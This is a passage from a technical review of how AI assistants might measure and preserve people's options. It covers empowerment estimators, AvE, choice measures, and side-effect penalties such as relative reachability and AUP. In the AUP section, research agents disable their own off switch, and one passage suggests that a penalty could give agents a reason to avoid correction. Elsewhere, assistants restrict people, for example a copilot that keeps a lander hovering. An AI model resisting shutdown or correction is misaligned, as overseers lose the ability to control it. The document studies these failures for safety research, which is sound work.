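Another grid in the same paper shows how much it can matter that an agent is able to react. A narrow corridor opens onto a large square whose cells alternate like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner at the end of the corridor, where it is likely to stay for a long time. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that commits to a sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on. Exact open-loop empowerment is therefore very low in the square and falls as the sequences get longer, so by that measure the agent should stay in the corridor. But an agent that observes its position can cross the square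 safely, and the learned skills reached many parts of it. An assistant that used the open-loop figure would try to keep a person in the corridor, even though they could reach many places in the square.

Later methods changed what the decoder receives. In *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN, 2018), the decoder predicts the skill from each state along the path. DIAYN therefore rewards taking different routes to the same shop, which would count as one option if only the destination mattered. Its objective also rewards acting as randomly as possible within each skill, so the full score no longer measures influence alone. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS, 2019) trains the skills together with a model that predicts their effects. A planner can then choose among skills, which is easier than choosing among individual movements.

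Ji and colleagues note that all of these methods optimise effective empowerment, since they measure only the skills the network has learned so far. Training usually keeps the skills equally likely. Ji and colleagues prove that this loses nothing in their setting, where the labels are continuous, because a policy can give a behaviour more weight by assigning it more labels. The effective empowerment of a trained set of skills is therefore a lower bound on potential empowerment, and how tight the bound is depends on the training.

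This training often stalls. At the start all the skills behave alike, so the decoder has nothing to learn from, and without a useful decoder the skills get no reward for becoming different. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. A low score may therefore mean that a state offers few options, or that the search for skills there failed.

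A measure of a person's options also depends on whose skills it counts. Gregor and colleagues argue that an option is of no use to an agent that cannot learn to take it. A learning algorithm controlling a simulated pair of hands might find thousands of distinguishable tunes on a piano whose owner can play only two. To count only those two, the assistant would need a model of what the owner can do. To count the tunes the owner could learn with practice, it would also need a model of how the owner learns.

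### Inverse and forward models

A decoder is an inverse model because it infers the action from the outcome. An alternative is to write mutual information as $H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$ and learn two forward models of the outcome, one that receives the action and one that does not. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the inverse model is usually easier to learn. On a grid, only one action takes an agent from a given cell to a particular adjacent cell, but an agent in a central cell could move to any of four cells. The forward model without the action has to represent all four, and a simple model that predicts their average will place the agent between them.

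Belikov also warns that the decoder must receive the starting state. Suppose someone always turns left in the kitchen and right in the hall. The turn carries a lot of information about which room they were in, even though they always turn the same way within each room. Pooling the rooms in the calculation can make this habit look like influence.

The two approaches also fail differently. With learned forward models $\hat{p}(s' \mid a)$ and $\hat{p}(s')$, the average of $\log_2 \hat{p}(s' \mid a) - \log_2 \hat{p}(s')$ over real examples equals the true mutual information, minus the average error of $\hat{p}(s' \mid a)$, plus the average error of $\hat{p}(s')$. Errors in $\hat{p}(s')$ raise the estimate, so it is no longer a lower bound.

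The effect can be large. Suppose a person can walk to a spot 5 metres to the left or 5 metres to the right, and ends up within about a metre of it. The person then has almost exactly 1 bit of influence. If the model that receives the action is perfect, and the model that doesn't is the single Gaussian distribution that best fits both destinations, the estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 26$, or 2.35 bits. If each spot is 50 metres away instead, the estimate rises to 5.64 bits, although the person still has two places to go.

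Forward models remain attractive because an assistant with a world model already has one and can use it to predict the effects of actions that nobody has taken. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, uses a pair of learned forward models to guide a robot's exploration, and notes that modelling errors may make the agent prefer states where its own actions increase uncertainty. This may be harmless or even helpful for exploration, but it would be a serious fault in an assistant meant to increase a person's control.

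### Estimating potential empowerment from recorded data

Most of the methods above require an agent to try its skills in the environment. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (October 2026), Garg, Myers and colleagues present what they describe as the first method for estimating potential empowerment from a fixed set of recordings. This setting is closer to that of an assistant that has logs of a person's behaviour but cannot run experiments on that person. The recordings consist of transitions (a state, an action and the next state) without labels for what the agent was trying to do, so there is no intention for a decoder to recover.

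The solution is to invent a set of $K$ skills and work out where each would lead, without carrying any of them out. For every skill $z$, a network learns an occupancy model $p^z(s^+ \mid s, a)$, the probability of being in state $s^+$ at a random later time after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the skill. The random time follows a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, so it lies about 100 steps ahead on average. The occupancies obey the rule

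$$p^z(s^+ \mid s, a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[s^+ = s] + \gamma\, E_{s'}\big[p^z(s^+ \mid s')\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[s^+ = s]$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, and $p^z(s^+ \mid s')$ averages over the skill's actions in $s'$. Either the clock stops at once and the agent is still in $s$, or it moves to the next state and the question starts again from there.

This rule lets the method join recorded pieces into new behaviour. If a log contains walks from home to a café on some days and from the café to a station on others, the model can give a probability of reaching the station from home, although nobody in the log made the whole trip. Garg and colleagues encode each state as 256 numbers to keep the calculation manageable. They represent each skill's future as a Gaussian of fixed width in this encoding, and the network learns its centre.

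Training also improves the skills. For a given state and skill, the method estimates how the mutual information would change if that skill took a different action there while everything else stayed the same. It then adjusts the skill to make its future easier to distinguish from those of the other skills. A penalty keeps the chosen actions close to those in the recordings. The occupancy models and the skills train together for a million steps.

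The estimate at a state $s$ is then

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{z} E_{s^+ \sim p^z(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\log_2 \frac{p^z(s^+ \mid s)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z'} p^{z'}(s^+ \mid s)}\right],$$

which compares each skill's future with the average future of all the skills. If all 50 skills lead to the same future, the ratio is always 1 and the estimate is zero. If they form five equal groups whose futures never overlap, the ratio is 5 and the estimate is 2.32 bits.

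With perfect occupancy models, this would be effective empowerment, which is a lower bound on potential empowerment. In practice, Garg and colleagues draw the future states from the learned model as well, so they measure the mutual information inside the model. This can be too high if the model separates futures that would coincide in reality. They make the same criticism of one of the methods they compare against.

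### The tests on OGBench

Garg and colleagues tested the estimator on OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. In a maze, the estimate peaked at the two corridor junctions and fell in dead ends. In a second maze, which had teleporters with random exits, the estimate collapsed at each teleporter's entrance, where the agent was about to lose control of its position. For a four-legged robot with a football, the estimate rose as the robot approached the ball, dropped when the robot kicked the ball away, and rose again as the robot caught up.

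A robot arm with a cube gave a less obvious result. The estimate rose as the gripper took hold of the cube, fell while the arm carried it through the air, and rose again when the arm set it down. Garg and colleagues explain that the gripper must stay closed to keep control of the cube, which leaves fewer ways to act. This explanation is reasonable, but if the estimate had been highest while the arm carried the cube, one could have explained that equally well, since the arm could then put it down almost anywhere. The paper has no exact values to check the estimate against, because they are intractable to compute in these continuous worlds.

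The researchers also adapted four earlier methods to recorded data, and none produced a comparable map. The adapted DADS gave its highest possible value almost everywhere. One contrastive method, which learns to tell real pairs of actions and outcomes from mismatched ones, found the coarse pattern but with a lot of noise, and another contrastive method failed. The fourth method gave almost unbounded values. However, three of the four measure how much the recorded actions reveal about the future, not the potential empowerment of learned skills, so their maps would differ somewhat even if every method worked perfectly.

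In a more practical test, an agent learned to reach goals in the same worlds, with a bonus for passing through states of high estimated empowerment. Across nine combinations of task and recordings, each run with five random seeds, the bonus improved on the basic agent in five and made little difference in four. Garg and colleagues tried three bonus weights for each combination and reported the best, which gives the bonus some advantage over an agent with nothing to tune. The result shows that the estimates are high at useful places, such as junctions and near footballs. It is only weak evidence that the number of bits is accurate, because any score that peaked in those places would probably have helped.

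### Three choices that shape the number

With $K$ skills, the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 5.64 bits for the 50 skills that Garg and colleagues used. An agent that can reach all 100 cells of a maze has 6.64 bits of influence, so 50 skills are too few even for that small world. If one person can bring about 1,000 distinct outcomes and another 100, both may score close to 5.64, and an assistant that cut the first person's outcomes from 1,000 to 100 might record no loss. Adding skills raises the limit but makes training harder. According to Strouse and colleagues, *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) found that methods like DIAYN could struggle with large numbers of skills, and proposed adding them gradually.

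As in the earlier methods for continuous worlds, the amount of noise determines which outcomes count as different. Without noise, the estimate jumps to $\gamma \log_2 K$ as soon as no two skills' paths share a state after the start, even if the paths run a millimetre apart. Garg and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one maze they varied this noise from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the final estimate hardly changed. That is reassuring about the choice of 0.01, but the estimate may have been stable because each skill's cloud has a fixed width in the internal code, which also blurs outcomes. The way the network spaces out states in that code therefore also affects which futures overlap.

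The penalty for departing from recorded behaviour had a much larger effect. Garg and colleagues multiplied it by ten in the football world, using recordings in which a robot near the ball nearly always dribbled it. Estimated influence had peaked at the ball, but with the stronger penalty it was lower there than in the surrounding area. Near the ball, every skill now made the robot dribble, so the skills led to indistinguishable futures. The recordings contained only one way of using the ball, so the estimate fell even though the ball was as useful to the robot as before.

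If the penalty is too weak, on the other hand, the skills can drift towards actions that the recordings don't cover, where the occupancy model has to extrapolate. Garg and colleagues found that the usable range of penalties spans about a factor of ten. They could recognise a good setting because a footballing robot clearly has more options near a ball. Nobody knows how many options a person has at each moment of an ordinary week, so there would be no obvious way to tell a good setting from a bad one for people.

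### Options that a person never used

Suppose an assistant applies this method to a year of one person's logs. The estimate could be informative for things the person does in many different ways, and it could even find new combinations, as with the walk from home to the station. But if the person has never boarded a train, the log contains no transition from the platform to a carriage. The other end of the line never appears among the outcomes during training, and the penalty discourages any action the person did not take, so the train can add to the estimate only through a guess.

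A fire exit is a harder case because it matters during a fire, and the log contains no fires. If the assistant blocked the exit, the estimated loss would be close to zero. The same goes for a right to appeal that someone has never exercised, or a savings account they have never drawn on. A person with settled habits would appear to have few options, and their assistant would have little reason to protect the ones they haven't used.

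Logs from other people could fill some of these gaps, since many people board trains, but the assistant would then have to judge whether this person could do the same. Someone in a wheelchair, for example, cannot use a staircase that most people can climb. The recombined skills can also exceed the person's abilities, because the algorithm may join the quickest and most precise moments of a year into a performance that nobody could sustain. An estimate from logs can therefore be too low where the person has been cautious and too high where the model is overconfident, and the logs alone do not show which has happened.

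### Why a lower bound is risky for comparing states

A lower bound can show that a person has at least a certain amount of influence, but an assistant usually needs to know which of two situations leaves the person with more. Suppose a kitchen offers four outcomes and a workshop offers eight, so the true figures are 2 and 3 bits. If the decoder recognises every outcome in the kitchen but only sorts those in the workshop into two equal groups, the bounds are 2 bits and 1 bit. Both bounds are valid, but they wrongly rank the kitchen above the workshop.

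We can be sure the workshop is better only if its lower bound is higher than the kitchen's upper bound. Without transition probabilities, the available upper bounds are mostly crude, such as the logarithm of the number of skills, and these crude bounds are often the same for every state.

The errors are also systematic. When an agent reaches a new state, the decoder has had no training there, so it predicts poorly and the reward is low, even if the skills lead to perfectly distinguishable results. The agent learns to avoid the state, and the decoder never gets the examples that would improve it. Strouse and colleagues call this pessimistic exploration. The reward is also low when two skills lead to the same place, but in that case more data would not raise it.

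To separate the two causes, Strouse and colleagues train several decoders and measure their disagreement as the entropy of their average guess minus the average entropy of their individual guesses. If one decoder is certain of skill A and another is certain of skill B, their average guess is an even split with 1 bit of entropy, while each individual guess has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both decoders guess an even split, the disagreement is zero. Adding this disagreement to the reward led agents to learn more skills in a small grid world and across 57 Atari games.

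An assistant could use disagreement among decoders as a warning that an estimate is unreliable. This would miss some cases, because decoders with the same training can be wrong in the same way, and decoders that have learned nothing may agree that every skill is equally likely. A game-playing agent can resolve disagreement by revisiting the unfamiliar state until its decoders agree, but this method is less suitable for an assistant, which would have to put a person into unfamiliar situations to improve its own measurements.

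Another problem arises if the assistant acts to increase the bound, because it can do so either by giving the person more influence or by making their existing influence easier to decode. Almost any decoder can recover the 4 bits in a person's choice among 16 settings of a panel of coloured lights. A choice among 16 letters to a friend also carries 4 bits, but a decoder that cannot read text would recover almost none of them. An assistant using that decoder would pick a desk with the panel over a desk with writing paper.

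## Cheaper substitutes for channel capacity

An assistant that learns while a person is using it must re-estimate the person's influence at every step, within a fraction of a second. Du and colleagues considered the existing methods for continuous worlds too slow for this, so they replaced channel capacity with a rough measure of how much the person's possible futures vary. Researchers trying to stop AI agents from causing accidental damage developed another substitute, based on how well an agent could still achieve each of a range of goals. Both are easier to compute than capacity, but they can rank situations differently, and goal-based measures usually describe the AI's abilities, not the person's.

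### The spread of random futures

In Du and colleagues' method, AvE (Assistance via Empowerment), the assistant learns from the reward

$$R(s) = R_{\text{original}}(s) + c\,\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s),$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and $c$ sets how much that estimate counts. To get the estimate quickly, a computer simulates several runs from the current state, choosing every action at random, and calculates the variance of the states in which the runs end. Ten runs of 20 steps take only 200 simulated steps, and there is no decoder to train or source distribution to optimise.

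Salge and colleagues had earlier counted the distinct states that such runs visited. Counting doesn't work in a continuous world, where almost every run ends somewhere slightly different, so Du and colleagues used the variance. On a pendulum, the variance had the same main features as known empowerment values, including a peak at the upright position.

The variance is a reasonable guide when actions have one kind of effect and noise is the same everywhere. In the linear model of the water-filling method, an action that moves the state further increases both the variance and the capacity. With several kinds of effect, two states can have the same variance but different capacities. This happens in the earlier water-filling example, where the squared gains add up to 5 in both states, so random pushes of equal average size in each direction give the same total variance.

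Uneven noise causes larger errors. Suppose the wind on a hilltop carries a balloonist 10 metres left or right, whatever the balloonist does. The variance of the landing position is 100 square metres, and the empowerment is zero. In a sheltered valley, the balloonist can choose to land 1 metre to the left or right, so the variance is 1 square metre and the empowerment is 1 bit. An assistant that maximised the variance would send the balloonist to the hilltop. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes uniform noise that is small compared with the effects of actions.

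### Tests on a grid and with a simulated lander

In the grid where blocks surround a simulated person, Du and colleagues mainly estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 runs and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of person and blocks. When they used the variance instead, the person still reached the goal in every trial, but the average number of steps rose from 4.8 to 6.71. When two blocks trapped the person in a corner, switching to the variance lowered the success rate from 100% to 99% and raised the average from 5.24 steps to 8.79. An assistant that knew the goal needed 4.1 steps. Du and colleagues explain that the less accurate measure occasionally led the assistant to put a block on the goal.

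They then tested the variance with people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot trained by reinforcement learning could override the player's controls. It observed the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the landing site. The researchers compared a copilot rewarded only for success with one that also received a bonus for the variance of the craft's final position over ten random runs.

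With simulated pilots, the bonus helped most when the pilot made random errors. On its own, a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that received the bonus. For a pilot that repeated its previous action 85% of the time, the bonus made almost no difference, as the success rate was 38.4% without it and 37.3% with it.

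The study with people had 20 participants, aged 21 to 49. Each practised for 25 episodes and then played 50 with each copilot, which continued to learn during play. The researchers varied the order of the copilots and did not tell participants how they differed. Participants landed successfully in 17% of attempts with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the copilot that had the bonus, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 out of 7, against 5.55). They rated their own control higher with it too (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

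This is good evidence that the bonus made the copilot more useful, but weaker evidence that the variance measures a person's influence. The person and copilot controlled the same craft, so the random runs measured what the craft could do, whoever controlled it. The copilot also received a reward for landing successfully. Du and colleagues tried values of the weight $c$ from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and used 0.001, which gave the best results. If the weight was too high, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. To find a good weight, the researchers had to know that the player wanted to land.

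### Options that random actions miss

Suppose a person can open a door by entering a four-digit code. A random run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering the right code, so the chance of finding it is only 0.1% in ten runs and 9.5% in 1,000. More runs would give a more accurate estimate of the variance in where the runs end, but that variance would still be tiny. If the door leads to a room 10 metres away and all the other runs end where they began, the variance is about 0.01 square metres. For someone who can only step a metre to the left or right, it is 1 square metre, or 100 times as much.

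Both people have 1 bit of empowerment, because the best source distribution gives the right code a probability of one half. If the person doesn't know the code, capacity overstates their options, since the calculation still finds the right sequence. Many useful human abilities also depend on sequences of actions that random runs rarely produce. Random keystrokes will almost never produce a valid job application, so an assistant using random runs would see little reason to protect someone's access to a word processor.

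The variance also depends on units. Suppose a person can put a chair in either of two places 2 metres apart in one room, and can set the temperature to 18 or 22 degrees in another. The variances are 1 and 4, so the second room scores higher. If the assistant records the chair's position in centimetres, the first room's variance becomes 10,000 and the ranking reverses, although each room still offers 1 bit of influence. Dividing every variable by its usual range would remove the units, but somebody would have to decide what range is usual and whether a full range of temperature matters as much as a full range of chair positions.

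Even with a single variable, the distance between options can affect the variance more than the number of options does. Two equally likely spots 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while five equally likely spots spaced a metre apart have a variance of 2. An assistant that maximised the variance would take away three of a person's five options if this moved the remaining two far enough apart.

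### Using the person's own behaviour

Another approach is to measure how varied a person's actual behaviour is. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to increase the choice available to another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. They define choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might occupy after $n$ steps of its usual behaviour. Entropic choice is the entropy of those states, $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$, which gives less weight to unlikely outcomes. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, and equals one-step entropic choice if each action always leads to a different state.

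Entropic choice is easier to estimate than empowerment because an observer can learn it from the states the leader visits, without a simulator. It equals the leader's effective empowerment in a world without chance, but if chance affects outcomes, it also counts some the leader doesn't control. The entropy is conditional on the helper's actions, so the helper can't raise the score by moving at random.

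A more serious problem is that good help can lower the score. Suppose a person has two equally good paths to work and takes each half of the time, so their immediate choice is 1 bit. A helper then clears the snow from one path. The person is better off and can still take the other path, but if they now use the cleared one 99% of the time, their immediate choice falls to 0.08 bits.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested helpers on two small grids. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In the other, the apple lay in a dead end, and the helper only had to keep out of the way. Helpers succeeded in both if they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to how much choice the leader would have later. Helpers that gave later choice a high weight but looked only a short way ahead kept the leader from the apple by blocking the dead end,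 because the leader would have few moves there.

They also ran AvE with horizons of one, three and 12 steps, and none worked on both grids. At one step, AvE left the door closed but didn't block the dead end. At three, it opened the door but blocked the dead end, and at 12 it left the door closed and blocked the dead end. The researchers suspect that AvE's practical score mixes the influence of both agents. They tuned only AvE's horizon, so other settings might have worked better.

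For larger tests, the researchers used immediate choice because it took much less computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand beside an apple at the same time to collect it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with one that acted randomly, while the leader's normalised reward was 94% and 4% respectively. A helper trained to increase the leader's immediate choice performed about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained this way protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward, perhaps because they received feedback at every step and not only when a pursuer caught the leader. In both games, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, so these results do not show that a helper could estimate it by watching the leader.

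### Relative reachability

Work on side effects begins with an AI agent that has a task, such as carrying a box across a room, and might break a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when an action makes other states harder to reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

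$$\rho(x;y) = \max_\pi E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty compares the agent's current state $s$ with a baseline state $b$:

$$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\{\rho(b;y) - \rho(s;y),\, 0\},$$

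where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't cancel losses.

Suppose an agent can reach four of five rooms, each a separate state. If it locks one of the four and unlocks the fifth, its empowerment stays at 2 bits because it can still reach four rooms. Without discounting, its relative reachability penalty is 1/5 because it has lost one room in five. Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss such exchanges, such as when an agent destroys one object and replaces it with a different one.

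The choice of baseline strongly affects what the agent does. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, some versions of the penalty lead the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it.

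A stepwise baseline avoids both problems. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, simulating what would follow in each case. With this baseline, relative reachability performed close to the best possible in the sushi and vase tests and in a third where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using a performance score hidden from the agent, so a designer without such a score might not do as well. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a driver's inaction would cause a crash, spilling coffee counts as harmless, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

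Computing the exact measure requires the reachability of every state from every other, or 100 million values for a world with 10,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states and giving more weight to those that people value. This would reduce the computation and might make the measure more useful, but somebody would have to choose the sample and the weights.

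### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, each defined by a reward function. For goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could obtain if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent the reward

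$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that three auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. If it pushes a crate into a corner, they are worth 10, 4 and 7. The total change is 9, and dividing by 30 gives 0.3. With the researchers' usual $\lambda$ of 0.67, the agent loses 0.2 from its reward.

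The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything a person wants. Turner and colleagues generated them by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and five such goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing the crate into the corner. They attribute this to a correlation between goals, where an action that ruins one goal often makes many others harder to achieve, including the one the designers had in mind.

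AUP also penalises increases in ability, to deter the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is switched off cannot achieve any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. In one test, agents penalised only for losing ability disabled the switch, while agents using the full method did not. The full method passed all five tests in the paper, but it used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead. A version that learned without this model failed the switch test. For an assistant, the penalty on increases also has a drawback, because it would discourage actions that open up new possibilities.

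### One learned goal in SafeLife

These tests used worlds with dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder benchmark. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before they could handle large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points by adding or removing certain cells, but its reward does not depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns around it.

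Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They first had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward and spent a million steps training a second network to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. They then fixed that network and trained the agent on its task for 3.9 million steps, penalizing changes in the estimate.

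The side-effect score compared the final green patterns with those that would have developed without the agent. Zero meant no disturbance, and each disturbed pattern added about 4. The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. The experiments generally used four sets of eight randomly generated levels per task, with several training runs for each set.

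| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Add cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Add cells, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | Similar | About 75% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, on any difference from the initial grid, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, but earned less reward in all three. When cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing. Another version of AUP, which used a random formula instead of the learned number, nearly halved side effects in the task with random cells but helped less in the others. A learned goal therefore seems to work better than an arbitrary one, but it is unclear what the network's number represents.

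The SafeLife results give less support to the explanation based on correlated goals. If each auxiliary goal is a noisy indicator of damage, adding more should help, as it did in the earlier grids, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one, and the researchers had no explanation. They suspect that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain the higher rewards. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving. The main tests used the levels the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels. Still, when every episode took place on a new level, all the AUP settings the researchers tried caused fewer side effects than PPO.

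Later methods keep the form of the penalty but change what it compares. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the losses across a set of imagined goals, so the agent can create new possibilities. The earlier off-switch test suggests that this could also give an agent a reason to avoid correction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the goal values with scores from separate evaluators, so its penalty need not measure options, and adjusts the penalty's strength after observed failures.

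### Average attainable value

A penalty for change does not say how much ability a state provides in the first place. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure this by averaging the value an agent could attain over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, E_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

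Here $V_R^*$ is the total discounted reward under the best policy for $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, its average reward. If it can move to either of two states and remain there, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With $k$ such states, POWER is $k/(k+1)$, so each additional state adds less.

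POWER is close to the earlier definition of option value. An owner who must choose between the two states before learning their rewards gets 1/2 on average, and one who can wait gets 2/3, so the option value is 1/6. Like option value, POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible goal is to be in the state where the agent is stuck, that state has the highest possible POWER. Computing POWER is simple but laborious, because it requires finding the best policy for each sampled reward function.

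Turner and colleagues use the measure to prove that, for most reward functions, the best policies tend to keep options open. The proof applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect that more choice will usually help someone whose goal is unknown. The result is about agents that act optimally, and particular goals can be exceptions, such as reaching an apple in a dead end.

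### Whose abilities the penalties protect

Relative reachability and AUP calculate what the AI agent could achieve with its own best policies, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli neither assume nor model anyone else's presence in SafeLife. If a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the key, it can still enter, so its abilities have hardly changed and the penalty is close to zero. If it gives its only key to a person who had none, it receives a larger penalty because it loses access, even though the person gains access.

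Including the person in the description of the world does not solve this. The state "the person is in the storeroom" remains reachable for the robot as long as the robot could unlock the door and let the person in, even if it never would.

These penalties protect a person's options only if the person can direct the AI to use the abilities it keeps. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli assume something like this when they describe designers who notice a mistake and correct the agent's reward function, after which the agent pursues the new goal. If correction always works, the designers can get anything the agent can still achieve. The benefit goes to whoever can make the correction, so a warehouse robot could preserve all its owner's options while blocking a worker's route home. The penalties also miss harm that barely affects the AI's own abilities, such as revealing someone's secret.

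The more direct approach is to calculate the value the person can attain across their policies. The measure of individual power does this with a model of how the person would pursue each goal. Suppose the person can enter four rooms, one of which is a storeroom. POWER under random rewards is 0.80 while the storeroom door is open and 0.75 once the robot has locked it. The 0.75 assumes that the robot won't open the door when asked. If the robot always would, with negligible delay, the person's POWER stays close to 0.80.

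## Contrastive estimation in an assistant that does not infer goals

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* learns from what a person does instead of simulating random actions. It estimates how much the person's actions influence later states and is rewarded for increasing that influence. The estimate comes from contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to tell real pairs of actions and later states from mismatched ones. This method works with images and needs neither a simulator nor a list of possible outcomes. However, a contrastive score cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples the network compares at once, so it can miss large changes in a person's options.

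### Picking the true future out of a batch

Take a batch of $K$ recorded examples, each consisting of an action and a state that followed it. For one of the actions, $a$, the network gives each of the $K$ states a number $f(a,s)$ and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$q(j \mid a) = \frac{e^{f(a,s_j)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f(a,s_i)}}.$$

Training raises the probability of the state that really followed $a$. The other $K-1$ states act as decoys. The contrastive score is

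$$L_K = \log_2 K + E\big[\log_2 q(\text{true state} \mid a)\big].$$

A network that has learned nothing gives each of the $K$ states a probability of $1/K$ and scores zero. A network that always gives the correct state a probability of one scores $\log_2 K$, which is the maximum because no probability exceeds one.

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced this score, known as InfoNCE, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first proof that it is a lower bound on mutual information. A short argument starts from the Barber–Agakov bound. Suppose that the true state sits at a random position $Z$ among the decoys, so that the network is a decoder guessing $Z$. Its score is then at most the information that the $K$ states carry about $Z$, given the action. That information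 is the average divergence between the distribution of the $K$ states when $Z$ is known and the mixture of these distributions over all positions. No other reference distribution gives a smaller average divergence than the mixture. Replacing it with a batch made up entirely of decoys can therefore only increase the result, and the increased result is exactly the divergence between $p(s \mid a)$ and $p(s)$, averaged over actions. This gives

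$$L_K \;\le\; I(Z; S_1,\ldots,S_K \mid A) \;\le\; I(A;S).$$

The network only has to compare candidates, whereas an ordinary decoder has to assign a probability to every possible action or image, which is difficult when there are too many to list.

In the example with four doors, the person has 2 bits of influence. With a batch of two, the decoy is the same room as the true outcome one time in four, and even a perfect network then has to guess, so the best score is 0.75 bits. It rises to 1.32 bits with a batch of four and about 1.97 with a batch of 64. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, conclude that the score never reaches the true value with any finite batch, and that it measures a different quantity from mutual information. (They also give a formula for the highest possible score. For a batch of four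 it gives 1.19 bits, which the four doors exceed, so the formula appears to be slightly too low. Their conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

### The ceiling

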